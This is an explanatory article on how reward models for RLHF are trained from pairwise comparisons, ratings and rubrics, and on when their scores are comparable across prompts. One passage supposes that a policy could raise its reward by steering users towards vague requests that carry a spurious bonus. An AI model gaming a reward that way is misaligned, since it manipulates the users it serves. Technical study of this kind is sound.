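# Pairwise comparisons, ratings, rubrics and cross-prompt comparisons: which human judgements give rewards that are comparable across prompts?

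## What does it mean for rewards to be comparable across prompts?

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's responses. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x,y), which should be higher for better responses. Developers build reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good response, but most people can recognise one. They pay annotators to judge thousands of responses (some projects use another language model as the judge), fit the reward model to those judgements, and then use its scores in place of the annotators' opinions.

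Annotators usually judge responses to one prompt at a time, but developers use the scores across many prompts. A developer who keeps the best third of a large collection of responses is in effect comparing, say, medical advice with limericks, and a training run that improves one answer at the expense of another is in effect weighing the gain against the loss. Comparability across prompts can therefore mean that a score of 5 stands for the same quality on every prompt, or that a gain of one point is worth the same on every prompt. Either can hold without the other, and both depend on what question the annotators answered.

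### From judgements to a trained model

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model built on GPT-3. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, the contractors ranked several responses to each of some 33,000 prompts from best to worst, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. The reward model started as a fine-tuned language model, with the last layer, which predicts words, replaced by one that outputs a single number. Third, the model fine-tuned in the first step (the "policy") wrote responses to prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the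 policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The policy does not maximise the bare score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who had earlier used the same scheme to produce summaries of Reddit posts, wrote the full reward as

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the weight of the second term, which penalizes the policy for drifting away from π₀. This penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores for very different text may mean little.

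Developers can also use scores to select responses without further training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. In selection across prompts, the developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps those with the highest scores overall, typically to make a dataset for later training. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) selected across prompts from a pool of four responses to each of 378 prompts, keeping the top 30 percent, or 454 responses, with no guarantee that every prompt would have a response selected.

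### Four questions for an annotator

The argument from here on uses three invented prompts, each with two responses. In Prompt A, a parent asks how much of a painkiller is safe for a small child. One response gives the right dose and the daily limit, and the other gives a dangerous dose. Prompt B is a request for a limerick about a lighthouse. Both responses are decent, though the second is a little flat. Prompt C is "make it better" with nothing attached, so neither response can help much. Suppose the six responses have the following true values, on a scale that annotators never see.

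| Prompt | Better response | Worse response | Gain from worse to better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the drug dosage | 8 | −2 | 10 |
| B, the limerick | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| C, the vague request | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An annotator working on *same-prompt comparisons* would see both answers to the parent and be asked, "Which of these two responses is better?" The developer records the winner. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to one prompt at a time. This saves effort, because a ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Some projects also ask how much better the winner is (strength of preference). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers often discard this extra detail and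 train only on which response won.

A *rating* judges one response by itself, as in "How helpful is this response, from 0 to 4?" For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, from at least three annotators per response. The annotators rated the two responses to each prompt one after the other, because the researchers had found that this gave better calibrated scores, so even these ratings involved some implicit comparison between responses to the same prompt.

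For a *rubric score*, somebody first writes a list of criteria for the prompt, and the annotator then answers a series of narrow questions. For the dosage prompt, these might be "Does the response state the highest safe dose per day?" and "Does it recommend more than that?", where a yes to the first adds points and a yes to the second subtracts them. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, works this way. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), physicians write the criteria for each conversation and give each criterion a nonzero value between −10 and 10. A language model then decides whether the response meets each one. The overall result is an average in which every conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has. Averaging this way assumes that a given score means much the same from one conversation to the next, although each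 conversation has its own criteria.

*Cross-prompt comparisons* drop the restriction to one prompt. The annotator sees the parent's question with its answer, and the request for a limerick with the limerick, and judges which response serves its own prompt better. This is an odd question, and few datasets include it. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) pointed out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the usual mathematics of reward modelling does not require the two prompts to be the same.

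### The Bradley-Terry model and the two losses

A choice between two responses is a yes or a no, whereas a reward is a number. The bridge between them is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians have long used to rank players from the results of their games. Applied to responses, it assumes that

P(y₁ beats y₂ on prompt x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

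The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give even odds. On the limerick, where the gap is 1, the model predicts that an annotator will choose the better response about 73 percent of the time. On the dosage, where the gap is 10, it predicts about one mistake in 22,000 judgements. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings.

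To train the reward model, the developer looks for the function r that makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the average over all recorded pairs of

L_BT = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost.

Annotators only name a winner, so the size of the gap between two responses has to be inferred from how often they disagree. Sun and colleagues spell out the assumptions that every response has a fixed true worth, that each annotator perceives it with some error, and that the difference between the errors on two responses follows a logistic distribution. (A normal distribution would give the psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model instead.) The spread of that distribution sets the unit for all gaps, and the formula assumes that the spread is the same on every prompt. If it were only half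 as wide on limericks, annotators comparing two limericks with a true gap of 1 would pick the better one 88 percent of the time, and the fitted gap would be 2.

Ratings need no such bridge, since they are numbers already. If h(x,y) is the rating that annotators gave, the developer minimises the average of

L_SE = (r(x,y) − h(x,y))²

This is the squared-error loss of ordinary regression, and Wang and colleagues trained their reward models with it.

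Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt affects the two losses differently. If we raise prompt C's scores from 1 and 0 to 7 and 6, the difference is still 1, so the Bradley-Terry probability is still 73 percent and L_BT does not change. Same-prompt comparisons, however many we collect, therefore cannot show that the shifted scores are wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. Squared error does penalize the shift. If annotators rated the two responses at 1 and 0, scores of 7 and 6 are each off by 6, for a loss of 36.

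Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the squared-error loss in a way that shows exactly where the extra information sits. For the n responses to one prompt, with errors e = r − h,

average of L_SE = average of (e − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

where a bar marks the mean over that prompt's responses. The term with ē depends only on how the responses to the prompt stand to one another. The other compares the prompt's mean reward with its mean rating. For the shifted scores of C the former is zero and the latter is (6.5 − 0.5)² = 36, so the whole loss comes from the mean. A Bradley-Terry loss has nothing that corresponds to it.

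Developers do adjust the zero point of their reward models, but they apply the same adjustment to every prompt, which does not remove offsets between prompts. Because shifting all rewards equally doesn't change their loss, Ouyang and colleagues shifted them so that the answers contractors had written as demonstrations scored 0 on average. Stiennon and colleagues did the same with human-written summaries. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a similar step that also fixes the variance at 1. In the example, subtracting 3 from all six scores still leaves the responses to C 6 points too high relative to the rest.

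### Order, units and levels

A reward model can thus be right about some things and wrong about others, so we distinguish three kinds of information that its scores may contain.

The least demanding requirement is *order within a prompt*, meaning that the better response to a prompt x has the higher score. Best-of-n needs only this. Adding any constant c(x) to a prompt's scores, or multiplying them by any positive factor a(x), doesn't change which response it selects.

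Rewards have *comparable units* when a gain of 1 is worth the same on every prompt. This matters when a developer has to accept worse results on one prompt to get better results on another. Suppose a careful version of a policy gives the right dose on A, but the flat limerick on B and the poorer reply to C. A polished version has the better limerick and the better reply to C, but gives the dangerous dose. Someone who counts wins prefers the polished version, two prompts to one. But in true worth the polished version gains 1 on B and 1 on C and loses 10 on A, so it totals 4 and the careful version totals 12. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) open *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with a similar case, in which a model that corrects a critical medical error loses on two prompts out of three. They prove that no training method using only the winners of same-prompt comparisons is guaranteed to find the model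 people would most want.

Multiplying scores by a factor that depends on the prompt causes the same problem. Dividing A's two scores by 10 gives 0.8 and −0.2, which shrinks the gain on the dosage to 1. Anyone who adds up gains will now give up the right dose in exchange for the gains on B and C, even though the order on every prompt is correct.

*Comparable levels* mean that a score of 5 stands for the same quality on every prompt. Selection across prompts depends on them. Choose the best three of the six responses by their true worth, and the set holds the good answer on dosage and both limericks, worth 8, 5 and 4. Now let the reward model add 6 to both scores of C:

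| Prompt | True worth | Reward after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| A, the drug dosage | 8 and −2 | 8 and −2 |
| B, the limerick | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 |
| C, the vague request | 1 and 0 | 7 and 6 |

The three highest rewards are now 8, 7 and 6, for responses worth 8, 1 and 0. Two replies to a request that nobody could have answered well have replaced both limericks, and the average worth of the set has fallen from 5.7 to 3. Picking three of the six responses at random would give 2.7 on average. The reward model would still get a perfect score on any test that compares responses to one prompt at a time, because it ranks all three pairs correctly.

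The shift did not change the units. The gains are still 10, 1 and 1, so a developer using these rewards would choose correctly between the careful and the polished policy, and would go wrong only when filtering the pool. Rewards can also order responses correctly across prompts but distort the gains. Suppose an annotator sorted all six responses into one list and the developer used their places as scores, from 6 for the good answer on dosage down to 1 for the dangerous one. Selection across prompts would then work, because a higher score would always mean a better response, whichever prompt it answered. But the gain on A would be five places and the gain on B one place, a ratio of 5 to 1 instead of the true 10 to 1. Adding or removing responses in the middle of the list would change the ratio again.

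Wang and colleagues were referring to reward levels when they explained why they preferred ratings. They wrote that under a Bradley-Terry reward model, a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another, whereas under their regression model it is. The claim about Bradley-Terry follows from the algebra, but the claim about regression holds only to the extent that annotators meant the same thing by a 4 on both prompts, which the loss function cannot ensure.

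### How pairwise comparison became the default

In the 2000s, several groups trained software agents on numerical rewards that people gave while watching them, according to *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The best known of these systems is TAMER, by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone. In 2011, two groups independently proposed learning from preferences instead of numbers, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023).

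*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made comparisons popular. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which they preferred, taking three to five seconds for a typical pair. The researchers chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Their experiment on this choice had no human raters. They used a computer's exact scores to test whether a reward model could learn more easily from comparisons or from scores. Comparisons did much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. This is decent evidence that comparisons make training easier, but the experiment didn't test how well people rate.

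The clips in a pair generally began from different situations. Christiano and colleagues remarked that this made the judgements harder to interpret, but it also meant that their contractors were comparing behaviour across contexts, which is roughly what a cross-prompt comparison does. Comparisons across contexts disappeared when the method moved to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, people chose the best of four continuations of a single text. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) notes that the change from four options to two came with the work on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues defended their choice of comparisons over ratings in a one-sentence footnote. InstructGPT then applied the same-prompt format to general instructions, where two prompts could be as different as a question about a dosage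 and a request for a limerick.

Developers have continued to collect ratings alongside rankings. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors grade responses from 1 to 7, but they used those grades to evaluate the finished models and trained the reward model on rankings alone. Lambert describes a similar practice as common today, with developers training on rankings and often keeping ratings as an additional annotation.

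## What can same-prompt comparisons reveal about other prompts?

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that the large majority of reward models in use learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Such comparisons can establish the order of the responses to each prompt. They show the size of the gaps between those responses only if annotators are equally error-prone on every prompt, and they never show how good the responses to one prompt are relative to the responses to another.

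### Why the level is free

Adding 6 to both scores of Prompt C did not change the Bradley-Terry loss, and neither does any other shift c(x) that depends on the prompt alone. In every pair of responses to one prompt, it cancels:

[r(x,y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x,y_l) + c(x)] = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)

A developer with a thousand prompts therefore has a thousand unknown constants, and more comparisons of this kind don't narrow down any of them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski add that, depending on c, the between-prompt share (the fraction of the variance in scores that lies between prompts) can take any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Two reward models can therefore have identical losses even if one gives every prompt the same average score and nearly all the variation in the other's scores lies between prompts.

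Ratings remove this freedom, because the squared-error loss pulls each prompt's mean reward to its mean rating. This works only because each rating describes one response by itself; a squared error on comparisons doesn't fix the level. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much money w they would pay to get the better response y′ instead of y, and fitted a reward model by minimising (r(x,y′) − r(x,y) − w)². This loss is also a squared error, but c(x) cancels out of it.

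We can picture the general rule using a graph with a dot for each prompt-response pair and a line between any two dots that annotators have compared. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that if the graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines joins any two dots, and if some set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the choice frequencies, then those scores are unique up to a single constant added to all of them. A convention fixes that constant. For instance, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero.

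Rankings of chatbots meet this condition easily. Sun and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two language models. It had collected 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, the dots are responses, and each response typically appears in only one comparison. Our six responses to Prompts A, B and C therefore form three separate pairs, each with its own free constant. To connect them, we would need at least two cross-prompt comparisons, say one between a dosage answer and a limerick and one between a limerick and a reply to the vague request. Annotators would have to make each comparison many times, because a single choice shows which response is preferred but not by how much.

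### When choice frequencies reveal the size of a gap

The units are a harder case, because under the right conditions same-prompt comparisons do contain them. If annotators choose one response with probability p, the Bradley-Terry model gives the gap as

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = log[p / (1 − p)]

If annotators pick the better limerick 73 percent of the time, the implied reward gap is 1. If they pick the right dose 99.995 percent of the time, the implied gap is 10. If their errors have the same spread on both prompts, the two gaps are on the same scale and the dosage matters ten times as much, a comparison that doesn't require any annotator to look at both prompts.

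To observe these frequencies, a developer needs many labels for the same pair, but Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair. One label on the dosage and one on the limerick both record that the better response won, so the two pairs look identical. The loss −log σ(d) keeps falling as the gap d grows, so if every response had its own adjustable score, training on single labels would push every gap towards infinity. Even a hundred labels per pair would not be enough to measure the dosage gap. With a true gap of 7, all hundred annotators would choose the right dose with a probability of 91 percent. With a gap of 10, that probability is 99.5 percent, so a developer who saw a hundred correct choices could hardly tell the two gaps apart.

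Any information about gap sizes must therefore come from similar pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), standard RLHF learns how strong a preference is entirely through the reward model's generalisation between comparisons. Suppose the training data include thousands of limericks with a flat last line, and these lose to livelier ones 73 percent of the time. A network that fits all of these comparisons will learn that a flat last line lowers the reward by about one point, even though each pair was labelled only once. This is a reasonable substitute for repeated labels, but it still depends on annotators making errors at the same rate for the same gap.

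They may not. Xing considers an annotator with limited attention, whose choices follow

log[p / (1 − p)] = η + β Δ

where Δ is the gap the annotator would see after full deliberation, β measures how much of it gets through, and η is a leaning that has nothing to do with quality, such as a taste for a familiar format. If β is the same for all comparisons and η is zero, the fitted rewards are the true ones multiplied by β, which does no harm. But suppose the annotators have no medical training and β is only 0.1 on the dosage prompt, against 1 on the limerick. The log odds on the dosage are then 0.1 × 10 = 1, and annotators choose the right dose 73 percent of the time, exactly as often as they choose the better limerick. The fitted gap is 1 on both prompts. This is the division by 10 that earlier made the policy with the dangerous dose look better than the careful one.

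In Xing's terms, a comparison can be "hard because close" or "hard because hidden", and the Bradley-Terry model treats both as a small reward gap. Collecting more labels doesn't distinguish the two cases. Xing shows that when η is zero, any proposed reward that orders each pair as the majority did can match the observed frequencies perfectly, because we can always set β to the log odds divided by the proposed gap. If η can vary too, the frequencies don't even determine the order. Where the order can be recovered, low attention (small β) still slows learning. The number of labels needed to identify the better response grows as 1/(β²Δ²), so cutting β to a tenth requires about a hundred times as many labels.

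Attention that varies among the responses to a single prompt can do more damage, because it can put them in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators favour the best response over each of the others with log odds of only ε, but favour the middle response over the worst with log odds of 5ε, because that difference is easy to see. The majority prefers the better response in every pair. Yet for small ε the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 2.7ε, 3.3ε and 0, so best-of-n would keep the middle response. Xing also found that votes on Chatbot Arena contain cycles too large to be sampling noise, which no single score per model can reproduce. This is good evidence that real choice frequencies depart from the Bradley-Terry model, but weaker evidence that attention is the reason, since voters who want different things could also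 produce cycles.

Whitfill and Slocum describe two easy choices. In one pair, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Annotators choose correctly nearly 100 percent of the time on both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements the same importance. Collecting more labels would not necessarily reveal fewer mistakes on the medical pair. Anyone can see a misspelt word, whereas recognising bad medical advice takes knowledge, so mistakes may well be more common there. Choice frequencies measure how reliably people can tell which response is better, but they show how much the difference matters only under the assumption of equal noise.

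### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum assume that a developer has consistent preferences over whole policies, and that training can reach only some set F of policies, because the network has limited capacity and must stay close to the model it started from. They prove that no algorithm given only the winners of same-prompt comparisons, however many, outputs the developer's most preferred policy in F for every possible F and every possible set of preferences.

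The proof needs only two policies and two prompts. Let F contain only the careful policy, which gets the dose right, and the polished policy, which writes the better limerick. Suppose one developer runs a general assistant. She values the gain on the dosage at 10 and the gain on the limerick at 1, so she prefers the careful policy. Another developer runs a site for poets where a pharmacist checks every medical answer before users see it, so he values the gain on the dosage at 1 and the gain on the limerick at 10, and prefers the polished policy.

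Both developers prefer the right dose to the dangerous one and the livelier limerick to the flat one, so their datasets are identical however many comparisons they collect. An algorithm given identical data must return the same policy to both, and that policy will be wrong for one of them.

The theorem covers only labels that follow the developer's preference without error, so choice frequencies carry no information. If the labels came from annotators with the same noise on every prompt, the first developer's annotators would choose the livelier limerick 73 percent of the time and the second developer's 99.995 percent, and a Bradley-Terry fit could tell the two datasets apart. This is why Whitfill and Slocum argue separately, with the spelling error and the scarcity of repeated labels, that frequencies are a poor guide in practice. Xing's model lets us extend the proof to frequencies. If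 each developer's annotators have a β of 0.1 on the prompt where that developer's gain is 10 and a β of 1 on the other, all the log odds are 1, both developers observe 73 percent on both prompts, and the same argument applies. The argument fails only for a developer who knows how the noise varies between prompts.

The theorem also describes a worst case. If some policy in F gives the best available response to every prompt, the order within each prompt is enough to identify it. The units matter only when improving one answer makes another worse. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss on 100 validation examples fell, but 27 percent of the examples had a higher loss than at the start. Some of these increases may be ordinary training fluctuations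 rather than trade-offs that a larger network would also face. Still, nothing in the data indicated which increases would be acceptable to the developer.

### What a developer can leave open

The same paper shows exactly how much of the reward a developer needs to know. Suppose the developer can compare any two policies, and the preferences are transitive, have no sudden jumps, and do not reverse when we mix both policies with the same third one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that these preferences amount to ranking policies by

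U(π) = Σₓ Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y)

for some reward r. They also prove that two rewards r₁ and r₂ give the same ranking of all policies if and only if

r₁(x,y) = a · r₂(x,y) + b(x), with a > 0

The factor a must be common to all prompts, but the offset b(x) can be anything. A policy's probabilities for the responses to one prompt add up to 1, so b(x) contributes the same amount to U whatever the policy does with that prompt. The totals for the careful and the polished policy on all three prompts (where the polished one also has the better reply to C) show the difference:

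| Reward | Careful policy | Polished policy |
|---|---|---|
| True worth | 8 + 4 + 0 = 12 | −2 + 5 + 1 = 4 |
| 6 added to both scores of C | 8 + 4 + 6 = 18 | −2 + 5 + 7 = 10 |
| Both scores of A divided by 10 | 0.8 + 4 + 0 = 4.8 | −0.2 + 5 + 1 = 5.8 |

The offset leaves the careful policy 8 points ahead, but the change of units puts the polished policy ahead. Choosing a policy therefore requires rewards with comparable units across prompts, but not comparable levels. The free constants c(x) in a Bradley-Terry model shift only the levels, so they don't affect the choice.

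This holds for policies that answer a single prompt and have no influence on which prompt comes next. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT this way, with each episode consisting of a random customer prompt, one response and a reward. In a longer conversation, an early reply affects what the user types next. If responses to vague requests get a spurious 6-point bonus, a policy can raise its reward by steering users towards vague requests, so differences in reward levels across prompts matter as well.

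The mix of prompts also affects the units. In the formula for U, each prompt appears once, and r has to reflect both how much a gain on that prompt matters and how often the prompt occurs. During training, gains on a prompt count in proportion to how often the developer includes it. Ignoring the drift penalty, doubling the share of medical prompts has the same effect as doubling all the gaps on them. The developer's choice of training prompts therefore helps determine how much a gain on one prompt counts relative to a gain on another.

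One way to learn the units without asking for numbers is to ask people which of two preferences is stronger. The ResponseRank paper notes that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of comparisons by strength identify the reward up to a linear transformation. But if each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, c(x) cancels from the difference in reward, so the rankings don't determine the levels.

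### Why a trained reward model has a level anyway

A reward model outputs a number for every response, so something must determine the constants that the data don't. If each response had its own adjustable score, the initial scores would determine them. A training step on a pair raises the winner's score by as much as it lowers the loser's, because the two derivatives of the Bradley-Terry loss are equal and opposite. This leaves the pair's midpoint unchanged, so each prompt would keep its initial average score.

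A real reward model uses the same parameters for all responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a model that starts as a random linear function of a language model's final embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent the text. For simplicity, suppose the embedding stays fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and the response. One feature might be "the response refuses to answer". Refusals usually lose to other responses to the same prompt, so training gives this feature a negative weight. That weight applies to every prompt, so a prompt whose responses are all refusals gets a low reward level, even though nobody compared it with another prompt. Another feature might be "the prompt is about medicine". It has the same value for both responses in a pair, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards and its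 weight receives no training signal. The weight stays at its random initial value unless the developer uses regularisation that shrinks unused weights towards zero.

The levels of a trained model are thus partly extrapolated from differences within prompts and partly dependent on where training happened to start. Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested whether these levels vary systematically with the prompt. They took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, sampled 32 responses to each from five language models, and averaged the reward scores for each language model on each prompt. They then tried to predict these averages from the prompt alone, using a linear model on an off-the-shelf embedding. All three reward models they studied were trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, so in theory the averages could have been arbitrary. For one of them, the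 OpenAssistant reward model, the prediction explained between 46 and 59 percent of the variance on held-out prompts, depending on the language model. Within single categories, it explained between 19 and 50 percent.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that a single scale may be the easiest for a network to learn when it is trained on many prompts with few responses each, or that responses such as refusals score low on every prompt. Their result rules out levels that are pure noise, but predictable levels can still be wrong. For example, a reward model that added 6 points to every response to a vague request would be very predictable. They also used the predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the highest expected reward. This worked well, but it doesn't show that the levels are correct, because it compares models on the same prompt, where any offset cancels. On the separate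 question of whether the levels track quality, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that they contain useful information.

Sun and colleagues make the stronger theoretical claim that, with enough annotated comparisons, the estimated reward "converges to the real reward value up to an additive constant". If that constant were the same for all prompts, reward levels would be comparable across prompts. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding of the prompt and response, and that annotators' choices are not too often near-certain. They then show that the network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones on average over pairs like those in the training data. From this they derive a bound on the error in reward differences, which holds "in a large subset of the embedding space".

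The bound applies to an average over pairs that resemble the training pairs. If these are all same-prompt pairs, it covers the gap between two dosage answers or between two limericks, but not between a dosage answer and a limerick. Adding a smooth c(x) to the true reward gives a function that predicts every same-prompt choice equally well, so the proof cannot exclude it. The comparison graph still has no links between prompts. A smooth network connects them only where responses to different prompts have similar embeddings, and an embedding that represents the prompt well will tend to keep those responses apart. If the training data include cross-prompt pairs, which the framework of Sun and colleagues allows and which they recommend, the reward is determined up to a single additive constant.

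Their bound also shows that large gaps are sensitive to small errors in the predicted probability. The error in a gap equals the error in the predicted probability p divided by roughly p(1 − p), which is about 0.2 for the limerick and 0.00005 for the dosage. If the model predicts 99.985 percent for the dosage instead of 99.995, its gap falls from about 10 to 8.8. An error of the same size on the limerick changes the gap by 0.0005. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing responses whose rewards are fairly close.

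### How developers fix the offset

Offsets between prompts survive a global normalisation like InstructGPT's. They became a practical problem when developers began combining several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained ensembles of five models that differed only in their random seeds, hoping that the models would make different errors. Cautious ways to combine the scores include taking the median or the minimum. But suppose three models' scores for the limericks differ only by offsets of 0, 6 and −6. The minimum is then always the score of the model with the offset of −6, and the median is that of the model with the offset of 0. Unless the models disagree by more than their offsets differ, the combined score for that prompt always comes from the same model.

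Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty to the training objective, proportional to

(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))²

The penalty depends only on the sum of the two scores in a pair, so it pulls their midpoint to zero without changing the gap between them. All the models in an ensemble then centre their scores for a given prompt on the same level. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar step, subtracting the average reward of the policy's own responses to the prompt, as a standard way to stabilise reinforcement learning. TRL, a software library for training language models, has a setting that penalises non-zero mean rewards.

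*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports a different remedy for scores that fluctuated widely during training. It adds a term to the loss that acts as a Gaussian prior with mean zero, in effect penalising the square of each score. For two scores, the sum of the squares is half the square of their sum plus half the square of their difference, so this penalty pulls the midpoint towards zero, like the other penalty, but also shrinks the gap. It shrinks large gaps most, because the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is close to zero once a choice is almost certain.

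| Source | What the convention fixes | Offsets between prompts | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Mean score of demonstrations is 0 | Remain | Unchanged |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Mean 0 and variance 1 over all prompts | Remain, rescaled | All multiplied by one factor |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Midpoint of each pair is near 0 | Nearly removed | Unchanged |
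| *ChatGLM-RLHF* | Every score is pulled towards 0 | Reduced | Reduced, large ones most |

Removing the offsets does not make the levels comparable. If we shift each pair in our example so that its midpoint is zero, the dosage answers score 5 and −5, and the limericks and the replies to the vague request both score 0.5 and −0.5. This removes the spurious 6 points on Prompt C, but it also removes the information that even the flat limerick, worth 4, is better than any possible reply to "make it better". The three highest scores now belong to responses worth 8, 5 and 1, which average 4.7. Selecting by true level would have given an average of 5.7.

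## Which training methods need comparable rewards?

Most single-turn training methods need comparable units but not comparable levels, as does choosing between whole policies, although a wrong level can make training noisier. GRPO, a very common method for reinforcement learning on language models, is an important exception because it rescales every prompt's rewards to the same spread, which discards the units whether or not they were correct. Levels also matter in conversations and agent tasks, where one action determines which context comes next.

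Best-of-n and training methods that select responses in the same way need only the order of the responses to each prompt. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, mention one such method, RAFT, which repeatedly fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n responses. The policy learns from one dosage answer and one limerick, regardless of how much higher each scored than the other responses to its prompt.

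### Why the level drops out of the policy gradient

Policy gradient methods adjust the network's parameters in the direction that increases the expected reward. For one prompt x, that direction is

∇ Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x)

because ∇π = π ∇log π. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses. A developer can therefore estimate it by sampling a few responses and multiplying each one's reward by ∇log π(y|x), the direction that makes that response more likely. Adding c(x) to all the rewards adds

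c(x) Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = c(x) ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = c(x) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the expected gradient stays the same.

Individual estimates do change, however. Suppose the policy gives the two replies to Prompt C equal probability, and a single parameter, the log odds of the better reply, controls the choice. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for the better reply and −0.5 for the worse one. With the true rewards of 1 and 0, a sampled reply yields an estimate of 0.5 or 0, which averages 0.25. With the shifted rewards of 7 and 6, it yields 3.5 or −3, which also averages 0.25. Each estimate is now 3.25 away from the average instead of 0.25, so the variance is 169 times as large and the developer needs 169 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

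The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b(x) from the rewards. By the same algebra, this does not change the expected gradient. In the example, a baseline of 6.5, the mean of the two shifted rewards, removes the noise by making both estimates 0.25.

A factor a(x) doesn't cancel, because it multiplies the whole gradient for prompt x. If every prompt had its own parameters, dividing A's rewards by 10 would only slow down learning on A. In a real network the prompts share parameters, so gradients from other prompts can outweigh the weakened gradient towards the right dose.

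### Where the baseline comes from

PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, takes its baseline from a value function, a second network that learns to predict the reward the policy will get. A response's advantage is roughly its reward minus this prediction. Subtracting the prediction would cancel the per-prompt offset c(x) if the value function had learned c(x) exactly, but at the start of training it hasn't. Wu and colleagues show that PPO can produce different policies from two reward models that differ only by c(x), even when it starts with the same value function.

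Part of the reason is that PPO reuses each batch of responses for several updates and limits how far the policy can move. Once a response with a positive advantage has become, say, 20 percent more likely, it stops contributing to the update. Suppose the value function predicts the true average reward of 0.5 for Prompt C, but the rewards are 7 and 6. Both responses then have positive advantages, 6.5 and 5.5. When the better response's probability has risen from 50 to 60 percent, it stops contributing, but the worse response still contributes and pushes the policy back towards itself. With the true rewards, the worse response would have an advantage of −0.5, so the update would not favour it.

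Wu and colleagues avoid the value function by sampling two responses per prompt and writing the gradient as the average of

½ (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) ∇log[π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x)]

so that c(x) cancels within every pair. In their experiments, this method earned more reward than PPO for the same drift from the starting model. It also updates on whole responses where PPO works token by token, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the offset.

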